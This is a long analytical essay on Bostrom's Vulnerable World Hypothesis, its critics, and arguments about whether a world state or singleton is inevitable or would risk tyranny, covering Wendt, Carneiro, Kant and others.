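Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* extends the argument from dangerous technology beyond nuclear weapons to inventions that nobody has thought of yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

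According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition describes today's world and has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
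- *Limited global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motivations.* People and states have the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent would now be about 1.2 billion people, more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change.

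### Four kinds of vulnerability

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The fissile material for a bomb turned out to be hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on physics would have left expelled students guessing at the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. In the optimistic version of the story, a few cities are lost, and governments might then confiscate glass and batteries and execute people for hiding them. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

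"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, will very probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization. The number of people with access matters just as much. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, the chance that at least one person able to make it is willing to use it rises from 0.1 percent with a thousand capable specialists to above 99.99 percent with ten million capable people.

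A Type-2a vulnerability arises when powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons, notably on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track, one explosion destroys other warheads over a wide area, and nobody can detect a launch in time. Whoever struck first would suffer fairly little damage. If a state loses *c* by striking first and *D* by being struck, attacking is better than waiting once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above *c*/*D*. If *c* is 5 and *D* is 100, any chance above 5 percent is enough. When retaliation is certain, *c* is almost as large as *D*, so a state would have to be nearly sure of an attack before striking first made sense.

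The harm in a Type-2a case can also be uncertain. Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. If they had found a 1 percent chance of this and needed ten more years to be sure, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligent machines could put those in the lead under similar pressure.

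In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. The example is "worse global warming", a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. No single driver or factory adds much to the warming, and few have a reason to stop emitting.

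Type-0 covers accidents. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Analysis suggests that the chance of this is practically zero, but analysis can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. An accident counts as Type-0 only if well-coordinated governments would also have gone ahead, believing the benefits to be worth the risk. This excludes the wartime decision to risk igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic bomb test, because rivalry between states would have been a major cause of the disaster.

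### Policing within states and governance between them

| Type | Case | Who causes the devastation | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people who have the means | Preventive policing in every state |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Governance between states |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Governance between states, usually with ordinary law enforcement at home |
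| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | Researchers or governments acting in good faith | More caution and better risk assessment |

The threat of punishment cannot deter Type-1 attackers who do not mind dying, so the police have to intercept them. Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a system he gives a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output, and the savings from reduced crime might exceed that.

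The system could also help despots suppress rebellion, and people who think they are always being recorded may become bland and conventional. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the data, but leaves open how well this would work in practice. He also considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he admits would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

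Domestic policing does little about Type-2a, because the danger comes from the states that control the police. It might make arms treaties easier to verify. But it could also increase the danger, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Addressing Type-2a requires a way to secure cooperation between states even when they have strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it.

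A Type-1 vulnerability can also lead to global governance, though less directly. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The amount of new authority needed depends on which state refuses. The great powers could jointly coerce a small state without any government above them, but coercing a great power would be about as dangerous as trying to disarm it.

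### Why milder measures fall short

Bostrom considers several less drastic remedies. Giving up technological progress would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. Selective restraint makes more sense, and he would discourage work on laser isotope separation, for example, because it could allow states to enrich uranium in smaller plants with less energy. More generally, he favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This can buy time, but it does not solve a problem caused by attack's lasting advantage over defense.

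Changing people's motives would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a new technology would need before it devastated civilization. If that number could be anywhere from the residual's present size down to three to six powers of ten below it, with each power of ten equally likely, then halving the residual changes the outcome only when the number is between half the residual's present size and its full size. That interval covers 0.3 of a power of ten, so the probability is between 5 and 10 percent.

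Motives are a problem for Type-2b as well. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small share of income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt enough people. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 percent to tempt them, would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent.

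Changing what actors want is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few governments would have to change. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks such a change would be difficult, but easier than reforming every potential mass murderer. This is a significant concession, because the case for governance between states is most direct for Type-2a vulnerabilities. Better relations would not guarantee peace, but they might last until the technology became less dangerous.

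The remaining possibility is to wait until a vulnerability appears and then cooperate. Bostrom doubts this would work, and points to the Cold War. Both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that countries solved ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, but phasing out a few industrial chemicals did not expose any state to attack.

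Even if states eventually agree, they might do so too late. Governments need years to negotiate and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The interval between discovering a danger and needing protection from it could be much shorter. A laboratory might publish a result, and by the next week a blogger might have explained how to turn it into a weapon. Bostrom adds that protection could even be needed before the danger is widely recognized, if people deny it or if explaining it would reveal how to cause it.

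### What the argument leaves open

Bostrom does not claim that the world is vulnerable. He regards this as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. The reason it provides for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that it is true, and he gives no verdict on whether that reason outweighs the objections. Write *p* for that probability, *D* for the harm that devastation would do, *s* for the share of the danger that new institutions would remove, and *C* for their cost, including the risk of abuse. New institutions are worth having if

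*psD* > *C*.

Bostrom focuses on the left side and deliberately says little about *C*. With *D* above a billion deaths, even a small *p* could justify a large *C*, but only if *s* is also substantial.

His argument also supports only the capacity to make states cooperate where failure would devastate civilization, such as in preventing wars between great powers and stopping arms races in weapons of mass destruction. The means need not all be legitimate, so a sufficiently dominant superpower could theoretically provide this capacity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways explosive growth could lead to global government. One country or coalition might become much stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger institutions to manage the change.

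Bostrom suggests that it may be prudent to start with the fields that seem most likely to produce black balls. In biotechnology, governments could track key materials and check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories. He warns that such measures protect only against some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. His case for much stronger global governance therefore depends on wanting a general ability to deal with any dangerous technology that is invented. Someone worried about one known technology could accept the hypothesis and still prefer an authority limited to that technology.

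### How likely is a black ball?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the working paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He had heard many people warn that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, but he had yet to see data showing such a trend. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. The most powerful weapons became enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar a nuclear weapon was about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons also need large support teams.

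This is a good reason not to treat Type-1 as an established danger. But it is weaker evidence about the future, because easy nukes would appear in the data as a sudden jump after a long period with no trend. It also has little bearing on Type-2a, because the damage that large states can do has indisputably grown. They had no nuclear warheads at the start of 1945 and about 70,000 in 1986.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It may be hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. He thinks people who look for new advantages of governance should look equally hard for new drawbacks. Bostrom can reply that his argument already allows for probability. But nobody knows *p*, and readers will tend to overestimate it if they think only about black balls, or overestimate *C* if they think only about tyranny.

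Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger more seriously but doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that could ever exist. Even inventing a cheap doomsday device would not show that somebody would almost certainly use it. A technology's danger also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is less dangerous when people have fire engines and flame-resistant materials. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make such destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger institutions. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

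Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Ordinary fires could not burn there, so its inhabitants would have little reason to fear fire. But once they understood enough chemistry, someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable for centuries without any warning in its history.

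Civilization may be vulnerable even without a black ball. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that harmless inventions can accumulate into a system that collapses when one part fails. If a system needs all of its hundred components, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the system has a 63 percent chance of failure. Modern farms, for example, depend on satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, while older farms needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. Engineers can build in backups, as they do for computer networks, but Manheim argues that competition usually rewards efficiency over resilience. Banning dangerous inventions would not reduce this risk, and a single worldwide system of control could be one more part whose failure affected everyone.

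### Could the remedies add to the danger?

Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalizes part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted during China's Cultural Revolution. If stronger surveillance and policing lead toward totalitarian rule, they could produce more would-be destroyers, which would then justify still more policing.

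The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how large the effect is. If surveillance stopped nine in ten attacks, attempts would have to rise tenfold for as many to succeed as without it. The worst system would therefore be one that is oppressive enough to make many enemies but not effective enough to catch them.

Ćirković would rather intervene earlier, by mapping how technologies depend on one another and finding the black balls before anyone invents them. Governments could then steer research away from them. But a map of undiscovered weapons would also be useful to people who wanted to build those weapons. Nielsen says the bomb designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer roughly what a crude nuclear bomb would need, but withheld the simplest method. A physicist read the interview and worked out the design.

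Other critics worry about who would decide what threatens humanity. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed making human survival the aim of security policy, with states and global institutions pursuing it through mutual restraint and resilience. Hobson and Corry (2023), in an article also called *Existential security*, object that security policies keep the habits of the national state, where leaders name a threat and claim exceptional powers to meet it. Emergency measures against a risk can last forever, because a risk may never pass the way a threat can. Hobson and Corry fear that a powerful group would pursue its own interests in the name of humanity, and they cite Bostrom's surveillance proposal as the most dramatic sign of where such thinking leads.

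Ćirković thinks they misunderstand Bostrom, who proposes harsher measures only for more severe threats. The correction is fair, since Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon all things considered. But somebody still has to judge how severe the threat is, and the public may be unable to check that judgment if the evidence is too dangerous to publish. Craig's objection to Deudney's union, that states will care more about who runs a regime than about its treaty's terms, also applies here.

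Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it protects ordinary liberties while detecting catastrophic plans. Existing systems usually have little outside oversight, so he expects better designs are possible, though he does not yet offer one. Even a perfect design would mainly help with policing individuals and leave open how to restrain the states that operated it.

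### Is "effective global governance" a mechanism?

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, safe first strike has a "trivial" solution, which is to prohibit all states from using the technology destructively. But in describing the semi-anarchic condition, he defines limited governance as the lack of any reliable mechanism for solving such problems. Effective governance then means whatever supplies that mechanism, so the claim that states need it is nearly true by definition, as is the claim that they need a "singleton" in the broad sense.

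Bostrom describes what effective global governance might do. It could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal to deter a breakout, in which a state rushes to rebuild nuclear weapons before others can respond. These are concrete mechanisms, much like those in Clark and Sohn's 1958 plan, and like that plan they depend on the consent of the great powers. Calling the governance effective assumes that those powers have already consented.

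Having the power to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee using it well. Many governments that could tax pollution within their borders subsidize it instead, because the beneficiaries are well organized and the victims are not. A world government might fail in the same way, and might even develop the most dangerous weapons itself to stay ahead of possible rebels. Bostrom recognizes that an ideology or special interest could capture a world government, but a government that failed like this would not be effective in the sense his argument requires.

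The hypothesis therefore strengthens the case for *some* dependable restraint between states, which might also be a concert of great powers or a self-enforcing agreement (one that each party keeps because it would be worse off breaking it). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable, and cites Bostrom's paper there.

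### Closing a vulnerability with defensive technology

A vulnerability can also end when people find an affordable defense. Bostrom allows for this, but thinks there may be no such defense against nuclear weapons, in which case the danger would be permanent. Supporters of rapid and open progress are more hopeful. They argue that cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could stop an engineered germ, and that more researchers working faster would be more likely to find a defense in time.

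Suppose a new weapon carries a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster until a defense arrives. The total risk is about 40 percent over a ten-year wait and about 23 percent over a five-year wait. Faster research might halve the wait, but a vaccine, for example, would still have to reach eight billion people after its discovery. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while the defense has to work almost everywhere. Faster progress would also bring the next weapon sooner. Speeding up protective technologies in particular is therefore likely to work better than speeding up everything. Nielsen points out that markets tend to undersupply such protection because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others.

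Defense has already helped with something close to a Type-2a vulnerability. In the early Cold War, American plans leaned toward striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Missile submarines made such a strike much less attractive because an attacker could not expect to find them all. This happened with no authority above the superpowers. The protection may have been weaker than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former American fleet commander who said that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. He also says that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten nuclear deterrence again, especially for countries with small arsenals.

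## Claims that political unification is inevitable

Some scholars think a single world authority will form eventually, whether or not anyone sets out to create it. If they are right, how long this will take matters more than the objection, made by most critics of world government, that nobody could build one.

In 2003, Wendt made the most elaborate case that a world state is inevitable. He guessed that it would emerge within 100 to 200 years, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. He starts from the harm war does. Under anarchy, a state with better weapons may win wars, so its rivals have to copy them or risk defeat, and weapons become more destructive over time. Deudney had treated this growth in destructive power mainly as a change from outside the international system. Wendt argues that competition between states under anarchy causes much of it, so anarchy gradually becomes harder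 for states to tolerate.

He agreed with Kavka that this pressure might lead only to a nuclear stand-off. To argue that a world state would follow, he needed a reason for people to extend their loyalties beyond their own countries, and he took one from Hegel.

### The struggle for recognition

People want recognition as well as safety. In Wendt's sense, recognizing someone means accepting that the person's standing limits what one may do to him. Slaves and enemies lack this standing, so others may kill them as they see fit. Wendt distinguishes "thin" recognition, which is equal standing under the law, from "thick" recognition, which is respect for what makes a person or group special. People never stop demanding thick recognition, but a world state has to guarantee only the thin kind, as long as people pursue the thick kind without violence.

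Unequal recognition tends to break down. People who lack it resist when they can, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. Hegel added that a master gains little from the respect of a slave he considers worthless, so the only lasting way to obtain recognition is to return it. Wendt claims that very unequal societies fail only in the long run, and admits that they have survived for long periods because people feared for their lives or had learned to think they deserved no better.

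Groups want recognition too, but sovereignty is an obstacle because it lets a state decide to kill foreigners without giving them a say. Wendt expects states to overcome this because those that recognize each other become members of a common group and gradually develop loyalty to it. That step is doubtful, since European states recognized each other's sovereignty in 1648 and went on fighting for three centuries.

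### Five stages

Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem that made the one before it unstable.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since all others are enemies | Rivals exhaust each other, or one conquers the rest and its victims rebel |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, but limited war is still legitimate | War grows costlier, and people object to dying in it |
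| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of a state that turns aggressive |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any member can leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition |
| World state | A common authority that enforces everyone's rights | Wendt thinks it would last, barring outside shocks |

States could skip a stage or slip back to an earlier one, but Wendt thinks they would eventually move forward again. For example, if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, their subjects would either have broken the empire apart or won equal standing within it.

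The last step is the hardest, because great powers gain most from their freedom to use force. Wendt expects weaker states and individuals to push them to take it. As destructive weapons spread, the weak can threaten the strong, as in his examples of North Korea and al-Qaeda. Smaller states could also federate into new great powers. He thinks rational great powers would eventually prefer enforceable law to a growing number of threats. But great powers have other options. After North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, they responded with sanctions and missile defenses, and none of them offered to place its own forces under a common authority.

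Wendt later decided that this step also needs a moral argument. In a talk published as *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), he imagined a world made up only of peaceful liberal democracies. Each would still claim the right to judge alone when to kill foreigners, although democrats believe that power should be accountable to the people it affects. The Iraqis who died after the American invasion of 2003 had no vote on it, and their families had no redress. Wendt thinks this contradiction would keep even a peaceful world unstable until it had a common authority. But democracies have always lived with the contradiction, and most of their voters seem untroubled by it.

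### Explaining a process by its end

Wendt's argument is teleological: it explains a process partly by the end toward which it moves. Most scientists distrust such explanations, but Wendt defends them with the example of how an animal develops. A puppy does not aim to become a dog, but it will become one unless disease or death intervenes, and an account of its growth that left out the adult dog would be incomplete. He thinks a system moves toward its end because its operating conditions, such as anarchy, make some arrangements unstable, not because the future causes the present. The system keeps changing until it reaches an arrangement that can maintain itself.

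Biologists know how puppies turn out because they have watched many grow up, but there is only one international system, and nobody has seen its final form. Wendt acknowledges this and suggests looking for indirect evidence in past mergers of political units, the formation of existing states and computer simulations.

Wendt concedes in a note that "inevitably" is not literally true, since an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state. These are all shocks from outside the system. A nuclear war would come from within it, because Wendt himself argues that competition under anarchy produces the weapons. The same process could therefore end in a war that destroys civilization, and his theory gives no reason to think a world state would come first.

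The best-known reply to Wendt is Vaughn Shannon's *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005). Constructivists hold that shared ideas shape what states want and that people can change those ideas. Wendt helped found this school, and Shannon accused him of abandoning it by treating a world state as certain. Shannon argued that, for a constructivist, history can move forward or backward, so a world state is possible but not inevitable.

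According to the joint abstract of Shannon and Wendt's exchange (2005), teleological thinking makes people aware of how their daily actions contribute to the eventual outcome, gives them hope for a world state, and supports the belief that collectives can decide their own fate. These may be good reasons to adopt the outlook, but they are not evidence that it is correct. Wendt gives a better answer in the original article, arguing that many routes lead to a world state and that people choose among them. On this view, people can decide how and when a world state arrives but not whether it does, which is the point Shannon disputed.

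Another objection is that institutions are path-dependent, so early and partly random events can shape them in ways that later generations find hard to change. An article in E-International Relations argues that this undermines every theory in which history moves toward a fixed end, including those of Kant, Marx and Wendt. Wendt allows for detours, but he has to show that none is permanent. Nuclear deterrence among a few great powers is the obvious candidate for a permanent detour.

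### Counting political units

Other writers predict unification from long-run trends. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and 193 at the time of the lecture. He called this trend almost irresistible and said its natural end was the political unification of the world. In an interview published with the lecture, he said this would take hundreds or maybe thousands of years.

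His figures point to the longer wait. If the number of political units fell by a constant proportion each year, it halved about every 310 years and would reach one around AD 4350. That date depends heavily on guesses about prehistory. In 2003 Wendt cited an earlier estimate by Carneiro of 600,000 units in 1000 BC, which gives about AD 4000. In his 2015 talk he dated the same 600,000 units to 5,000 years ago, which gives about AD 5300. For a world state to arrive within Wendt's 100 to 200 years, the number would have to halve every 13 to 26 years.

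*Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) measured political integration in 289 archaeological traditions covering the past 12,000 years. It fitted a quadratic curve to the data and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000. The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the land area of the largest empires and found three sudden increases, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. His trends also put a single world polity well over a thousand years away.

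The journalist Robert Wright offered a reason for the trend in *Nonzero* (1999). The title refers to non-zero-sum situations, in which people can gain together or lose together. Wright argued that better communication, transport and weapons create more of these situations over larger distances, and that societies organized to benefit from them outcompete the rest. He used this to explain why villages gave way to chiefdoms and then to states, and he expected governance to become global in the same way. But people can often share such gains without a common government. Countries deliver one another's mail under a treaty, for example, so Wright's argument is a better case for more international cooperation than for a world state.

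### Do the trends point to one state?

The number of states has risen since the Second World War. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, although this exaggerates the increase because some independent countries did not join at first. If there were about 70 independent states in 1945, the same calculation from Carneiro's starting point would have put unification at about AD 3600. Sixty years of decolonization delayed the projected date by more than seven centuries.

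Wendt counts the rise in the number of states as support for his theory. Empires denied their subjects recognition, and he thinks people will accept a larger union only after they have won recognition as nations. This is plausible for some countries, and several former Soviet satellites did join the European Union soon after regaining their independence. But if mergers and breakups both support the theory, it cannot be tested by counting states.

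Counting states also gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. An alternative is to square each country's share of the world's population, add up the squares and divide one by the total. The result is the "effective number" of states, which is low when a few states hold most of the people. By rough population figures, it was about 8 in 1920, when the British Empire and China each had nearly a quarter of the world's people, and it is about 14 today. The largest state also covers less land than it did in 1920. By Taagepera's figures, the British Empire then covered 35.5 million square kilometers, about a quarter of the world's land. Russia, now the largest country, has 17 million.

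A century of fragmentation does not refute a trend that has lasted for thousands of years. Taagepera puts the Mongol Empire at 24 million square kilometers, a size no state exceeded for about six hundred years. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a cycle in which large powers rise and decline, with occasional "upward sweeps" to a size not seen before. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* argues that decolonization has partly hidden the trend, which continues through successively larger leading powers (the Dutch, the British, then the Americans) and the growth of international organizations. Both developments are signs of integration, but neither requires any great power to give up its army.

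### Unification by conquest

The causes of past unification are a bigger problem for these forecasts than the choice of measure. Carneiro developed his theory after living among the Kuikuru, an Amazonian people whose farms were more productive than those of the Inca but who lived in an independent village of about 145. He concluded that farming alone could not explain the Inca state. Both regions had wars, but defeated villagers in the Amazon could move to another part of the forest. Those in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru had desert on both sides, so they had to submit. As winners absorbed losers, villages grew into chiefdoms and then states.

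Other scholars dispute how constant such warfare was, but *Political Integration without Warfare* accepts that governments ruling several communities most often began with conquest or the threat of it. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* likewise treats conflict between groups as a pressure that favored larger societies.

The whole planet now resembles one of Carneiro's valleys, because a defeated country has nowhere else to go. But his mechanism also requires conquest, and Deudney pointed out that nuclear powers can no longer conquer one another. Conquest produced most of the historical trend, but it cannot unite the strongest states. Wendt argued in 2015 that skeptics must explain why consolidation would stop, and he found it implausible that two remaining states would balance each other forever. Nuclear deterrence is one explanation, and it could stop consolidation while many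 more than two states remain.

In his lecture, Carneiro left open whether unification might come through some new, voluntary process, but in the interview he said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. East Germany is a counterexample, since it voted to join West Germany in 1990, but it was a failing state joining a richer one with the same language. No great power has voluntarily merged with a rival.

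Even successful conquests often did not last. In the sixteenth century, the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left defeated chiefs in charge of their own people, and one of them later stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, replaced defeated chiefs with his own relatives. A world state that left national governments in place would resemble Coosa, and few countries would agree to let a world state replace their leaders as Powhatan did.

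### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely true than not. He points to the trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international organizations, for which he cites Wright's book. He also thinks support for a singleton could grow as global coordination problems become more pressing.

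Bostrom argues that a singleton could form without conquest by conventional armies. One group might gain a decisive lead through artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Improved surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could also help a singleton to form, and might then make it permanent by preventing any internal challenge. Cryptography could hinder a singleton, because as more of life and business moves online, people who can hide their messages and transactions are harder to control from a center. Bostrom notes that this would be less of an obstacle to a singleton based on shared values than to one that relies on strong central control. People who think a singleton would do more harm than good might also prevent one by resisting it.

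The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than Wendt's because a singleton need not be a state and "eventually" sets no deadline. If a singleton had a 5 percent chance of forming each century, the total chance would pass one half after fourteen centuries and then approach certainty. But if each singleton also had a 5 percent chance of breaking up each century, the world would spend only about half its time under one in the long run.

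### Inevitable, necessary and in time

None of these arguments shows that a world authority would arrive soon enough to control a particular technology. If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be 13 percent over 200 years, the upper end of Wendt's guess, and practically zero by AD 4000. A technology that becomes dangerous within a decade leaves even less time.

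Wendt and Bostrom also think that a disaster such as a nuclear war could speed up unification. A world state formed this way might prevent later catastrophes, but it would come too late to prevent the one that led to it.

Necessity does not make a world authority inevitable, either. In *World State Formation*, Chase-Dunn (1990) argued that competing states may be too dangerous for humanity to keep, and that world civilization cannot survive if war remains an accepted way to settle disputes. Even if he is right, humanity may fail to create the authority it needs.

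The belief that a world state is coming could still affect when it comes. Wendt advises governments that accept his theory to join international institutions early and bargain for good terms, which would bring a world state about sooner. He also warns that people could use the same belief to justify war against anyone who resisted.

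## The tyranny objection

A world authority could prevent the catastrophe and still leave people worse off if it became a tyranny that nobody could remove. Einstein, Morgenthau and Deudney all worried about this. Their worry involves several claims about what keeps governments tolerable, some much better supported than others.

### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Kant thought a world republic was correct in theory. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that states can leave their lawless condition only by submitting to common laws, as individuals do. But states refuse, so he settled for a voluntary alliance against war, which he called a "negative surrogate" for the republic. In the *First Supplement*, he added that many separate states, even in a condition of war, are preferable to a merger under one superior power. He thought such a power would become a "soulless despotism" and keep the peace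 by weakening everyone in "the burial ground of freedom". He wanted peace to rest on a balance among vigorous competitors.

*Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) draws on Kant's other writings to explain why a world state might be more despotic than France or Prussia. Kant expected governments to improve because their subjects can criticize them in public and rulers have to reckon with that criticism. Rivalry between states helps, because military power requires wealth, and a country grows rich only if its ruler leaves industry and commerce some freedom. A world state would have no rivals, so its rulers would lack this incentive. Their decisions would also be so remote from daily life that few people would pay attention to them. Fang doubts that better communications would solve this, since governments have stronger motives to use new technology for control than citizens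 have to use it for debate.

The point about rivalry is only partly right, because foreign threats have also given rulers reasons to conscript, tax and silence their subjects. North Korea has faced powerful enemies for over seventy years without becoming freer. As for remoteness, Fang cites research showing that political participation falls as communities grow. But in many countries more people vote in national elections than in local ones, presumably because they think more is at stake. A world government that decided important questions might therefore hold people's attention better than Fang expects.

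Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues instead that Kant objected to forcing states into a world federation but kept the federation itself as an ideal. On her reading, people who live under no laws gain something from even a bad government, but citizens of a state already have laws, and a despotic federation could destroy those laws and the institutions through which a free people governs itself. Fang answers that Kant knew most states had begun in violence, and that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. Kleingeld's reading of Kant's objection rules out something like Russell's ultimatum but allows a federation that states join freely, whereas Fang thinks the objection counts against any world state.

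### No exit and no rivals

A bad state today has neighbors, and they limit the damage it can do. Sometimes they use force, as Vietnam did when its invasion of Cambodia ended the Khmer Rouge's rule in 1979. Sometimes they help just by giving people somewhere to go. Roughly three million people had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands of East Germans escaped that way, and their government collapsed within months. A world state would have no neighbors to intervene or take people in. Bostrom relies on the same point when he concedes that a whole civilization could go bad at once.

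*The Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, from the Cato Institute, supports globalization but objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". This freedom is already limited, since most people who want to leave a bad country cannot get permission to enter a better one. A federal world state that let everyone move between regions with different laws might offer more choice than the present system, but only as long as the central government tolerated those differences.

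Advocates of a world state usually point to the people anarchy might kill, while Deudney's republican tradition is also concerned with the people governments kill. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the number killed by totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century at over 100 million. That is about as many as died in the two world wars, though some victims, such as those of the Holocaust, belong in both totals. These deaths are a good reason to fear a world state that became totalitarian, but they also count against anarchy, because the regimes were sovereign states and no higher authority could stop the killing.

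### Could a world tyranny last indefinitely?

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote for Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving toward a market economy.

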